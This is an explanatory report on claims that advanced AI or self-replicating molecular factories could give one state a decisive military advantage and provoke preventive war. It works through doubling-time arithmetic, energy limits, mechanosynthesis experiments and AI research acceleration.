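# Decisive military advantage from advanced AI and nanotechnology, and the risk of war over a coming breakthrough

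## What is claimed about AI, nanotechnology and war?

Since the 1980s, a few writers on technology and security have argued that one state could get so far ahead in a single technology that no army, alliance or nuclear arsenal could hold it back. The two technologies they have in mind are factories built from molecular machines, which could copy themselves and make weapons in enormous quantities, and artificial intelligence (AI) at least as capable as people. The fear of war arises because a rival that expected to be at the leader's mercy once the technology was finished might attack before then.

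That sounds like one claim, but it is really four, and the argument needs all of them:

1. The technology gives its owner overwhelming power over every other state.
2. The owner's lead lasts long enough to use that power.
3. A rival sees the breakthrough coming.
4. The rival believes that force can stop it.

If the technology does not give overwhelming power, the leader has better weapons, as leading states often do. If the lead is too short, rivals get the technology at about the same time. A rival will not act if it does not foresee the breakthrough, and it has little reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail or to bring ruin on itself.

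For a war to start, though, the rival only has to believe that the first two conditions are true. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI could ever give one country such dominance. They still take the danger seriously, because a government that believed in the threat might risk even nuclear escalation to avert it. Governments can also misjudge who is behind a breakthrough. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was built by DeepMind, a British-based company owned by Google's parent. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

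A faster advance in AI could also give one country a larger lead but its rival less warning. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the United States and China in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If AI leapt ahead very suddenly, China might be caught by surprise. If it advanced slowly, the United States might never get a decisive lead. The argument for war is strongest if AI advances over months or years, fast enough to frighten China but slow enough for it to react.

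Delaney also puts rough numbers on a chain of this kind, to test a forecast by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors. They expect great powers to sabotage or even bomb each other's AI projects rather than let a rival reach superintelligence alone. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets there by itself. He gives a 60% chance that China then takes action, from cyberattacks upwards, that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of a forced slowdown without war. The same figures give about a 17% chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which is the case most likely to lead to war. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a sequence of events can be unlikely even when each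 step is more likely than not. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are less alarmed and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

### The two technologies

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would build products by positioning molecules according to a program. It would also build copies of itself, so a few assemblers could become many without an outside factory. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The wider term, molecular manufacturing, means large-scale production by assemblers or by factories built from molecular machines.

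The definition has to include factories because Drexler changed his mind about the design. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he wrote that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines." He now preferred what he called nanofactories, desktop-sized or larger and fed with simple chemicals. He expected a factory weighing 10 kilograms to make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. This probably changes the argument about war less than it seems to. A factory that can make its own weight in goods within hours could presumably make the parts of a second factory, and the number of factories would then keep doubling, much as the number of assemblers would.

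Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Definitions vary, however. Burdette and Demelash require AGI only to match or exceed people "across a broad spectrum of tasks", whereas Delaney reserves "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. He adds that no single threshold is decisive. Crossing one a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because that depends on the size of the gap between the two countries.

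As of December 2026, AI is much further along than nanotechnology. AI is advancing fast and armed forces already use it; Patell and Guest note that in 2025 the US military made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Nobody has built an assembler. Laboratories are only in the first stages of mechanosynthesis, the making of chemical bonds by mechanically bringing the reacting parts together. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports work on a silicon surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms. It describes individual operations of this sort as a recent achievement, and reliably building extended structures as still a key challenge. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) deals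 with the two basic operations, donation (adding atoms) and abstraction (removing them). Even optimists put several steps between this work and an assembler. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) describes early demonstrations leading to assemblers with microscopic moving parts, then to smaller ones, and only "eventually" to huge numbers of nanoscale machines working in parallel.

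### Where the argument came from

Drexler's 1986 book is best remembered for "gray goo", the fear that runaway replicators might consume the living world, but the same chapter also warned of what he called a more traditional danger, governments. Drexler argued that a state with the first assemblers "could rapidly create a decisive military force", and he gave three reasons. Assemblers could multiply until they were abundant within days. They could copy existing weapons in much better materials. And because they would build with atoms, which are well understood, engineers could practice what he called design-ahead, designing new weapons in advance so that they were ready to build on the day the first assembler worked.

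Drexler made similar claims about AI. AI systems might serve as weapon designers, strategists or fighters, and they would speed up the development of assemblers. AI that could build better AI would bring an explosion of capability with effects that are hard to foresee. He also argued that molecular machines and AI, unlike nuclear weapons, could help a state seize territory and then govern it, a difference that matters a good deal to the later debate. He concluded that "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead", which is already an argument for racing. He wrote there about what the leading state could do, and hardly at all about how a frightened rival might respond.

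Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a nanotechnology conference in 1995 that molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the world balance of power. Stanford's article *Nano-tech*, which quotes the speech, also reports his warning that clumsy restrictions might hold back useful commercial work while those who ignored them gained an irrevocable advantage.

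M. A. Gubrud of the University of Maryland considered assemblers and AGI together in an argument about war between rivals, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He wrote the paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He defined AGI as machines "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, whether or not the machines were conscious or resembled a brain. He reasoned that people limit the pace of arms production because they tire, make mistakes and go home at night. If AGI replaced them, a war industry could run without people and, in principle, build more of itself, though more slowly than assemblers would. AI could therefore lead to much the same dangers even if assemblers proved unworkable. This part of the paper has held up best, because there has been little progress towards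 an assembler since.

Gubrud did not expect any country to gain a decisive lead. He thought a country that spent heavily would be ahead by a few years at most, with its rivals hurrying to catch up. Nuclear weapons, in his view, would continue to deter attack until molecular machines were very refined, and even then politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He expected several powers to develop the technology at about the same time, and he feared a confrontation between rough equals more than the triumph of one. But he held that states would still fear being left behind, and he called this fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. Patell and Guest make a similar point about perception nearly thirty years later.

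Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as Mateusz recounts in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. The definition in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. Patell and Guest, who take their definition from another scholar, require that the holder get its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and be able to keep that position indefinitely. All three definitions describe a lead in power large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, whether or not it chooses to.

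This definition sets a very high bar. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to get the political result it wanted. The definition also doesn't limit how much harm a state might suffer in using its advantage. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is almost certain to prevail, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would prevail with negligible harm to itself. A country with a decisive advantage could still decline to use it, for instance because a few surviving enemy warheads threatened its cities.

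The argument moved from futurist conferences towards policy in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months in AI could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. The same year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists the belief that powerful AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage among the assumptions of one school of thought. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two assumptions behind this belief. The first is that AI will not spread gradually through many economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, because the leading state might not then gain a decisive military advantage. The second is that AI could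 undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of stability

The fear of war over a coming breakthrough is a fear of preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 because it worried about what Iraq might do with a bomb years later, although no Iraqi attack was on its way. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The textbook example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai desert. Strategists find pre-emption much easier to defend, since the attacker believes war is coming anyway and chooses only who shoots first, whereas a preventive attacker chooses to start a war based on a forecast.

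Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. Mateusz, for example, imagines China launching a "pre-emptive military strike" to keep the United States from acquiring decisive AI. By the definitions above, that strike would be preventive, because the United States is developing AI and has no attack under way.

Whether a nuclear-armed state needs to fear a rival's breakthrough depends largely on its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. The classic means of retaliation is missile submarines hidden in the ocean. As long as enough of them would survive any attack, a rival's new technology does not make it safe to attack that state.

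Two further terms, both from the Cold War, describe how tempting it is to move first. In a remark quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in nuclear arms talks with Russia, defined crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability as the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. Gubrud applied the terms to all kinds of weapons. In this broader sense, a crisis is stable when neither side gains much by striking first, and an arms race is stable when neither side gains much by building faster than the other.

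Arms race stability and crisis stability do not always go together. For example, two countries might have air forces of equal size, with all their planes parked in the open near a shared border. Neither country may gain much from buying a few more planes, since the other would match them, so the arms race is fairly stable. In a crisis, however, whichever side took off first could destroy the other's planes on the ground, and both sides would know it. Gubrud believed that self-replicating factories would remove both kinds of stability at once.

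## How could self-replicating factories turn a short lead into military superiority?

An ordinary arms factory adds to an army at a steady rate, but factories that can also build factories add more every month, so the side that starts first widens its lead with each round of copying. Gubrud bases his claim that such factories would make arms races unstable mostly on this difference.

*Nanotechnology and International Security* describes a buildup in three stages. Machines that Gubrud calls primary replicators first make only copies of themselves, perhaps once every fifteen minutes, and could use up the available material or energy within hours. They then build secondary production systems, which are machines for making particular parts and products, in minutes to hours. The secondary systems make the weapons, or join together to become them, which takes minutes to hours more. The buildup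 could take as little as a day, and its size would depend only on the supply of energy and of common light elements such as carbon.

These figures describe a mature technology. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need more energy, special feedstocks and controlled surroundings such as vats of fluid. He did not show how he arrived at fifteen minutes, but the figure is close to what others had calculated. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, cites an estimate by Drexler that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in about the same time. Freitas thought a stripped-down replicator, with perhaps 70 million atoms and arms that each place about a million molecules a second,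 might copy itself in around 100 seconds.

Drexler's estimate comes from *Nanosystems* (1992), the technical book behind most of these numbers, which gives varying figures. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) quotes the book's more cautious claim that production systems could double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the *Nanosystems* design for a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of goods an hour. The factory could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own parts. The published estimates therefore range from under two minutes to nearly three hours, and all are design calculations for machines that nobody has built.

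The machines would be fast because they are small. A robot arm's tip moves at roughly the same speed whatever the arm's size, but a tiny arm has a much shorter distance to cover. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* therefore gives copying time as roughly proportional to a machine's length, and predicts that large replicators made of ordinary parts would copy themselves slowly.

### What a head start is worth

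Suppose two states start with equal stocks of factories and have the same doubling time, T, but one starts earlier by a lead time, L. When the follower begins, the leader has already doubled its stock L/T times. From then on both stocks double in step, so the ratio between them stays the same:

R = 2^(L/T)

Gubrud wrote that each generation of replicators a side falls behind puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If replicators double every fifteen minutes, a one-hour lead gives four doublings, or a 16-to-1 advantage. If they double every year, which would be very fast for ordinary industry, a six-month lead gives only half a doubling, or an advantage of about 1.4 to 1.

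| Doubling time | One-hour lead | One-day lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | resources run out first | resources run out first |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 17 million to 1 | resources run out first |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | resources run out first |
| 1 year | 1.0001 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

The military advantage from a lead depends on how many times the leader's factories can double during it. A one-hour lead with fast factories can therefore give a larger advantage than a six-month lead with slow ones. Growth must slow before a state reaches the largest advantages this calculation predicts, because a kilogram of replicators that doubled every fifteen minutes for a whole day would outweigh the Earth.

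The formula also assumes that the two sides are equally good at copying, which Gubrud himself thought unrealistic. Suppose both sides start together with equal stocks, but one side's replicators take fifteen minutes to copy themselves and the other's take twenty. After five hours, the faster side has doubled its stock twenty times and the slower side fifteen times, so the faster side is ahead by 32 to 1. A side that starts late can also catch up by starting with more factories. At fifteen minutes per doubling, having sixteen times as many cancels a one-hour lead.

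A leader's growth stops when its material or energy runs out, and a follower with equal resources then catches up. Suppose each state starts with a kilogram of replicators and has the resources to make a billion tonnes. At fifteen minutes per doubling, that takes forty doublings, or ten hours. A leader with an hour's start reaches its limit when the follower has about 60 million tonnes, a sixteenth as much. The follower keeps doubling and draws level an hour later. In the long run, the ratio between the two depends on their resources, whoever started first, so if the leader controlled twice as much material and energy, the ratio would settle at 2 to 1.

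This gives the leader a rather narrow window. Early on, its 16-to-1 advantage means sixteen kilograms against one, which is too little to be militarily useful. By the time the advantage amounts to an overwhelming force, the follower is only a few hours from catching up. The leader also has to stop copying its factories at some point to make weapons, and the rival's factories keep doubling while it does. A short lead is therefore most useful to a state that has designed its weapons in advance and is ready to use them, or at least threaten to, almost immediately.

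If the lead is long enough that the rival is still months away from its first replicator, the leader has time to fill its arsenal to the limit. Gubrud did not expect so large a lead, because he thought the cost of developing a replicator early would rise steeply with each year gained, so even countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind.

### The energy limit

Energy would probably slow a very large buildup long before the carbon ran out. Freitas cites Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of product, for designs not specially made to save energy. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 million megawatts on average.

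This rough calculation is the report's own, not Drexler's or Freitas's. Making a billion tonnes of product at 100 MJ per kilogram would take 100 exajoules, a sixth of the world's annual energy supply. Even if the factories used that entire supply, the job would take about two months.

The answer depends heavily on how much energy construction takes, and estimates differ enormously. Drexler thought nearly reversible processes, which recover most of the energy they use, might reduce it to 0.1 MJ per kilogram, although Freitas knew of no design that could do this. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* compares the energy needed to that released by burning the same mass of wood or coal. At the other extreme, Freitas and Merkle calculated that an early assembler they designed would use thousands of megajoules per kilogram, far more than the gut bacterium *E. coli* needs to copy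 itself.

| Basis of the estimate | Energy per kilogram | Time for a million tonnes | Time for a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly reversible processes (Freitas, after Drexler) | 0.1 MJ | 5 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| Burning the same mass of wood (Foresight Institute) | about 19 MJ | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| *E. coli* (Freitas and Merkle) | 48 MJ | 42 minutes | 1 month |
| Designs that do not save energy (Freitas, after Drexler) | 100 MJ | 1.5 hours | 2 months |
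| An early assembler (Freitas and Merkle) | 3,800 to 15,000 MJ | 2 to 9 days | 6 to 25 years |

The times in the table assume the whole world's energy supply. A state with a sixth of it would need six times as long. At 100 MJ per kilogram, it would take a year to build the billion tonnes, but only about nine hours to build a million tonnes, which is equivalent to a billion one-kilogram drones. That energy requirement rules out Gubrud's one-day buildup on the largest scale but still allows an enormous arsenal.

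The bottom row matters more for a race, because the first state to succeed would presumably start with crude machines. If those machines used 40 to 150 times as much energy as the mature designs, the leader would expand most slowly during the period when its lead was supposed to be decisive.

The factories could build their own power supply, but their doubling time would then depend on how quickly a power source produces as much energy as it took to make. Freitas estimates that at most 10 MJ of visible sunlight falls on a square metre in an eight-hour day. A square-metre solar collector that weighed a kilogram and took 100 MJ to make would therefore need at least ten sunny days to collect the energy for a copy of itself, even if it wasted nothing. A much lighter collector might do it in a day or two, which is still far longer than a doubling time of fifteen minutes.

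Factories could partly avoid the limits on power supply by using fuel as a raw material. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, an earlier book by Freitas, includes Drexler's example of a factory that makes diamond-like material from hydrocarbons and air. The reaction releases about 12 MJ per kilogram more than the machinery uses, though later assembly steps would use some of that surplus. A state with large stocks of oil or gas could then build without drawing on its power grid for as long as those stocks lasted.

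Nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat, whatever the source. Freitas calculated how this would limit gray goo, and the physics is much the same for an arms factory. He considered replicators that could copy themselves every 100 seconds at 100 MJ per kilogram. If the Earth's average temperature had to stay below 27°C, they could grow at full speed only until they reached about 50 million tonnes worldwide. After that, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, and the last seventeen doublings would take about seven months. A buildup inside one country would have less area over which to shed its heat.

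Scarce elements could also slow replication, because replicators can copy themselves only as fast as they can obtain the scarcest ingredient. Freitas found that the standard designs use so much sulphur that replicators foraging for it could take 19 to 41 times as long to copy themselves. This would hardly affect a government that had stockpiled sulphur, which is cheap.

Heat would also make a large buildup hard to hide. Freitas thought that careful monitoring could catch runaway replicators early, and a rival might detect an arms buildup the same way. But the rival would have little time to respond, and a state could keep its designs and first few kilograms of replicators secret until the day the buildup began.

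### What military analysts made of it

By the 2000s, "nanotechnology" meant two different things. Governments were funding research on materials and devices with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), such as stronger composites and smaller sensors. The other meaning, molecular manufacturing, was much more speculative and got almost none of the money.

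In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2005) surveyed mainstream military research on nanotechnology. The Pentagon's share of the main US nanotechnology programme rose from $70 million in 2000 to $243 million in 2003, and he estimated that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He expected lighter vehicles, metal-free guns and ammunition, tiny robots, and sensors scattered over battlefields, most of them at least ten years away. These could matter a good deal in a war, but none of them copies itself, so a lead in making them does not grow by doubling.

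Altmann wrote that molecular manufacturing was not obviously impossible, so people should take it seriously, but he left it out of the study for reasons of space. His arms control proposals deal mainly with nearer-term weapons. Ibrügger (2005), in *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology*, quotes him as writing elsewhere that the first user of fast, self-replicating military production could in theory "achieve a runaway advantage, with ensuing world dominance".

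The German politician Lothar Ibrügger wrote his report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries. The April 2005 version is a draft that represents only his own views, not NATO's. Most of it concerns ordinary military nanotechnology. Ibrügger noted that nobody had invented a self-replicating assembler and that prominent scientists doubted anyone could. He found it more plausible that robots of different sizes would assemble small parts into progressively larger ones until the product was complete.

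Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy officer writing in a military journal, wrote about molecular manufacturing because he thought it potentially the most dangerous form of nanotechnology. In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), he argued that after a buildup of weeks or months, a state with the technology could "promptly and easily overwhelm" any enemy without it. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Mike Treder, who co-founded the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, imagined molecular manufacturing in portable factories that made their own weight in goods every day. He warned that once a state had approved a design, it could produce vast numbers of new weapons overnight.

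The doubling formula partly reconciles Vandermolen's weeks or months with Treder's single night. Factories that make their own weight in a day double in total mass about once a day. Starting from one kilogram, a state would need thirty doublings, or about a month, to have a million tonnes of them. It could then produce a million tonnes of weapons in a day. So the overnight surge is possible only for a state that has already spent weeks multiplying its factories, perhaps for civilian reasons. A large civilian industry of this kind would worry the state's neighbours, since it could always produce an arsenal within a day. Treder similarly concluded that it would be nearly impossible to know how much war-making capacity a neighbour might soon have.

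These writers all worked from ideas that Drexler had popularized, and none of them tested his figures, so they should not be counted as independent sources. Their arithmetic also leaves out design, since a state can double its factories every day and still have nothing worth building with them. Vandermolen did notice this problem, and he expected design to become the hardest and most expensive part of production once manufacturing was cheap.

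### Can anyone build such a factory?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He had two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He thought a machine would need to hold about ten atoms in place at once to control a reaction, and that many manipulators would not fit in so small a space. He also thought the atoms would stick to the manipulator and could not be released. Drexler replied that a reaction needs only about three atoms under control, and that experimenters had already picked up single atoms and put them down again. Rintamaki gives a sympathetic history of the dispute.

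Drexler and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Rintamaki believes Drexler won, but adds that nearly all the public money went to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology. Altmann thought the 2003 exchange "did not bring much clarification", and he knew of no refereed paper that criticized the basic concept, which mainstream scientists had mostly ignored.

According to Ibrügger, the US House of Representatives' version of a 2003 bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and what stood in its way, but the final Act asked only about "molecular self-assembly". The US National Academies took up the question of feasibility in their 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*. Their committee accepted that Drexler's kind of system could be analysed in theory, but held that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of such systems.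 It favoured funding researchers who could tie the theory to experiments. Doubling time and energy use depend on these unknowns, so the committee's conclusion also applies to any forecast of a one-day arms race.

Drexler moved further away from the free-living replicators of his first book. He told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that his concept did not include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. In the desktop factory of *Nanosystems*, thousands of specialized arms and mills each do one job, and only the whole factory could make another factory. This design makes an accident with runaway replicators much less likely, but it does little to ease an arms race.

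Early experiments show that Smalley's sticky fingers problem is real, but that chemists can sometimes design around it. Blue and colleagues used a molecule that stands upright on a silicon surface and holds a pair of carbon atoms at its tip. They pressed a second silicon surface against the tip and pulled it away. Either the carbon stayed behind on the second surface, or the molecule kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom loose. The carbon was bonded almost equally strongly to the molecule and to the silicon, so it stayed behind about half the time (107 of 197 attempts). They then made a similar molecule that held its carbon more strongly, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and it removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

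Cowie and colleagues, at the same Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, kept the carbon where they wanted it by covering the silicon with hydrogen and then stripping two hydrogen atoms from the chosen spot, which left the carbon only one good place to bond. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also added carbon to carbon already in place, and the hardest step worked in 27 of 32 attempts. Freitas and Merkle, long-standing advocates of assemblers, are co-authors of both papers, so it would be good for another laboratory to repeat the work.

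A 93% success rate is still very low for a machine that builds machines. At that rate, the chance of nine correct placements in a row is about even, and the chance of a hundred is less than one in a thousand. Freitas's simplest replicator has 70 million atoms, and Drexler wanted no more than one error in a trillion operations. Correcting mistakes will help, and Blue and colleagues did pick up some stray silicon atoms. The gap in speed is even bigger. Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, brought the surfaces together in tiny steps and took a new image after each one, whereas Drexler's arm would perform a million operations a second.

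Rintamaki lists five milestones toward molecular manufacturing: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and finally an object large enough to see. The 2026 experiments are somewhere around the second.

AI could shorten the remaining development time. Its clearest successes in molecular design so far are with proteins. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Rintamaki describes proteins that assemble themselves into molecular machines as a second possible route, and perhaps a step toward the stiff, diamond-like machinery Drexler envisioned. AI has a smaller role in the work on silicon, where Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to sort images showing the state of a molecular tool.

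The slow progress since 1992 may be a poor guide to the future if AI takes over much of the research. Gubrud wrote that if assemblers came before human-level AI, the world would have a better chance to get used to the idea of industry that copies itself, but if they came afterwards, the step from the first breakthrough to full-scale deployment would more likely be too fast to control. Human-level AI now looks much more likely to come first.

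## How could advanced AI give one state a decisive advantage without assemblers?

A state with very capable AI but no assemblers would still have to make its weapons in ordinary factories, from steel, explosives and computer chips. AI could help the state outpace its rivals by taking over research and by running and expanding industry. The AI could also harm rivals directly by finding and exploiting flaws in their software.

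Gubrud thought AI could give one state a decisive advantage without assemblers, because people limit arms production. This assumes that materials are plentiful, and in *Nanotechnology and International Security* he argued that most countries have the natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed. They lack the skilled labour to build one. Educating an engineer takes about twenty years, but a state could make as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers could run. He also expected an automated war machine to obey orders even in a futile arms race, which people would resist.

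This is a bit too strong, even by Gubrud's own account. He thought the superpowers could have made several times as many nuclear weapons during the Cold War at a tolerable cost, but that they saw no reason to. So demand limited production too. Still, if a government wants more weapons and lacks the labour to make them, AI could remove that limit.

### AI that speeds up research

AI research requires computer chips, electricity, data and people who decide what to try. It produces a better AI model, which can then do part of the next round of research, so progress can reinforce itself. The same models could help design weapons.

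METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

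METR staff also spent eleven weeks studying research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

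Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The redactions make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. They also suggest that Anthropic believes its rivals could catch up faster if they knew how it works.

How much further could the speed-up go? METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz extrapolates from this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what would happen next. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

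1. Better models supply more research labour.
2. More labour adds to the total research effort.
3. More effort produces better models.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and a million AI researchers would be little use if most of them were waiting for chips. He thinks a doubled pace with no sign of this bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the worry, but chips could still become the limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case better ideas would not help much without more computing power.

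The gains are uneven as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The models' judgment has improved less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

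Weapons research needs physical tests and a good deal of judgment. Suppose a new missile takes eight years to develop, four for design and analysis and four for building and testing prototypes. AI that did the design work ten times faster would cut the total to about four and a half years, and even instant design would leave the four years of building and testing. Simulation could replace some of the tests, but engineers would need real measurements to know whether to trust it, especially for a weapon unlike any before it.

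This limit largely doesn't apply to software weapons, since an AI can write and test them on the same computers. Research is therefore likely to give a state better cyberweapons, and better control software for its existing drones, well before a new kind of aircraft.

### AI that runs and expands industry

An automated industry uses energy, raw materials and AI-directed machines to produce goods, including weapons. It can also produce more machines and factories. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

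Growth could begin before there were many robots, with AI directing human workers. *The industrial explosion*, Forethought's main account of the idea, suggests that this could make workers about twice as productive and organizations about three times as effective. If people who had lost office jobs also doubled the manual workforce, physical output could rise about tenfold. All these numbers are guesses, and the threefold gain from better organization, on which the total depends heavily, seems particularly hard to verify in advance.

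After that, robots would gradually replace the human workers, and growth would depend on how quickly robots and factories could make more of themselves. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder describes the method in an interview with Forethought, *How fast is post AGI growth*. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, including the machinery and material needed to make more machinery. Binder uses them to estimate how fast the whole system could expand if labour were free.

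Annual doubling would be extraordinary, as economies have recently taken about thirty years to double, but it would still be thousands of times slower than Gubrud's replicators. Robot production currently grows even more slowly, with an average doubling time of about three years according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Manufacturers cannot speed up much until they have built new factories. They also depend on high-precision reducers, the gearing that lets a robot's joints move accurately, and the supply of these caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, so at the average growth rate manufacturers would take about fifteen years to reach it.

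Forethought expects industrial growth to accelerate later and more slowly than software progress. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less and robot technology in one to four years. A developer can also use a better model as soon as it is ready, while robots can't build more robots until the parts arrive.

Even a doubling every year would not turn a short lead into dominance. Forethought's more ambitious case, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), needs growth that keeps getting faster. More output would buy more AI and robots, which do more work and raise output again. For illustration, Forethought uses this equation:

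Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one and the gap widens.

Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, and two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40. If the larger initially grows at 3% a year, the smaller initially grows at 2%. After thirty years, their outputs are 600 and 100, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. Three years later, the ratio is about 51. The equation gives the larger country infinite output a few months after that, so it must stop being accurate before then. How much the lead has grown by the time it does depends on physical limits that the equation leaves out.

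The example also assumes that the two countries grow separately. If all the other countries traded with each other, a leader with a quarter of world output would face a bloc with three quarters, and the bloc would outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25%. Forethought thinks AI could plausibly raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

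The leader would then have to limit trade, which could be very costly, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips. Forethought imagines output on both sides temporarily falling to a third of its previous level, and argues that a country might accept this if its economy was about to double every year, or even every week.

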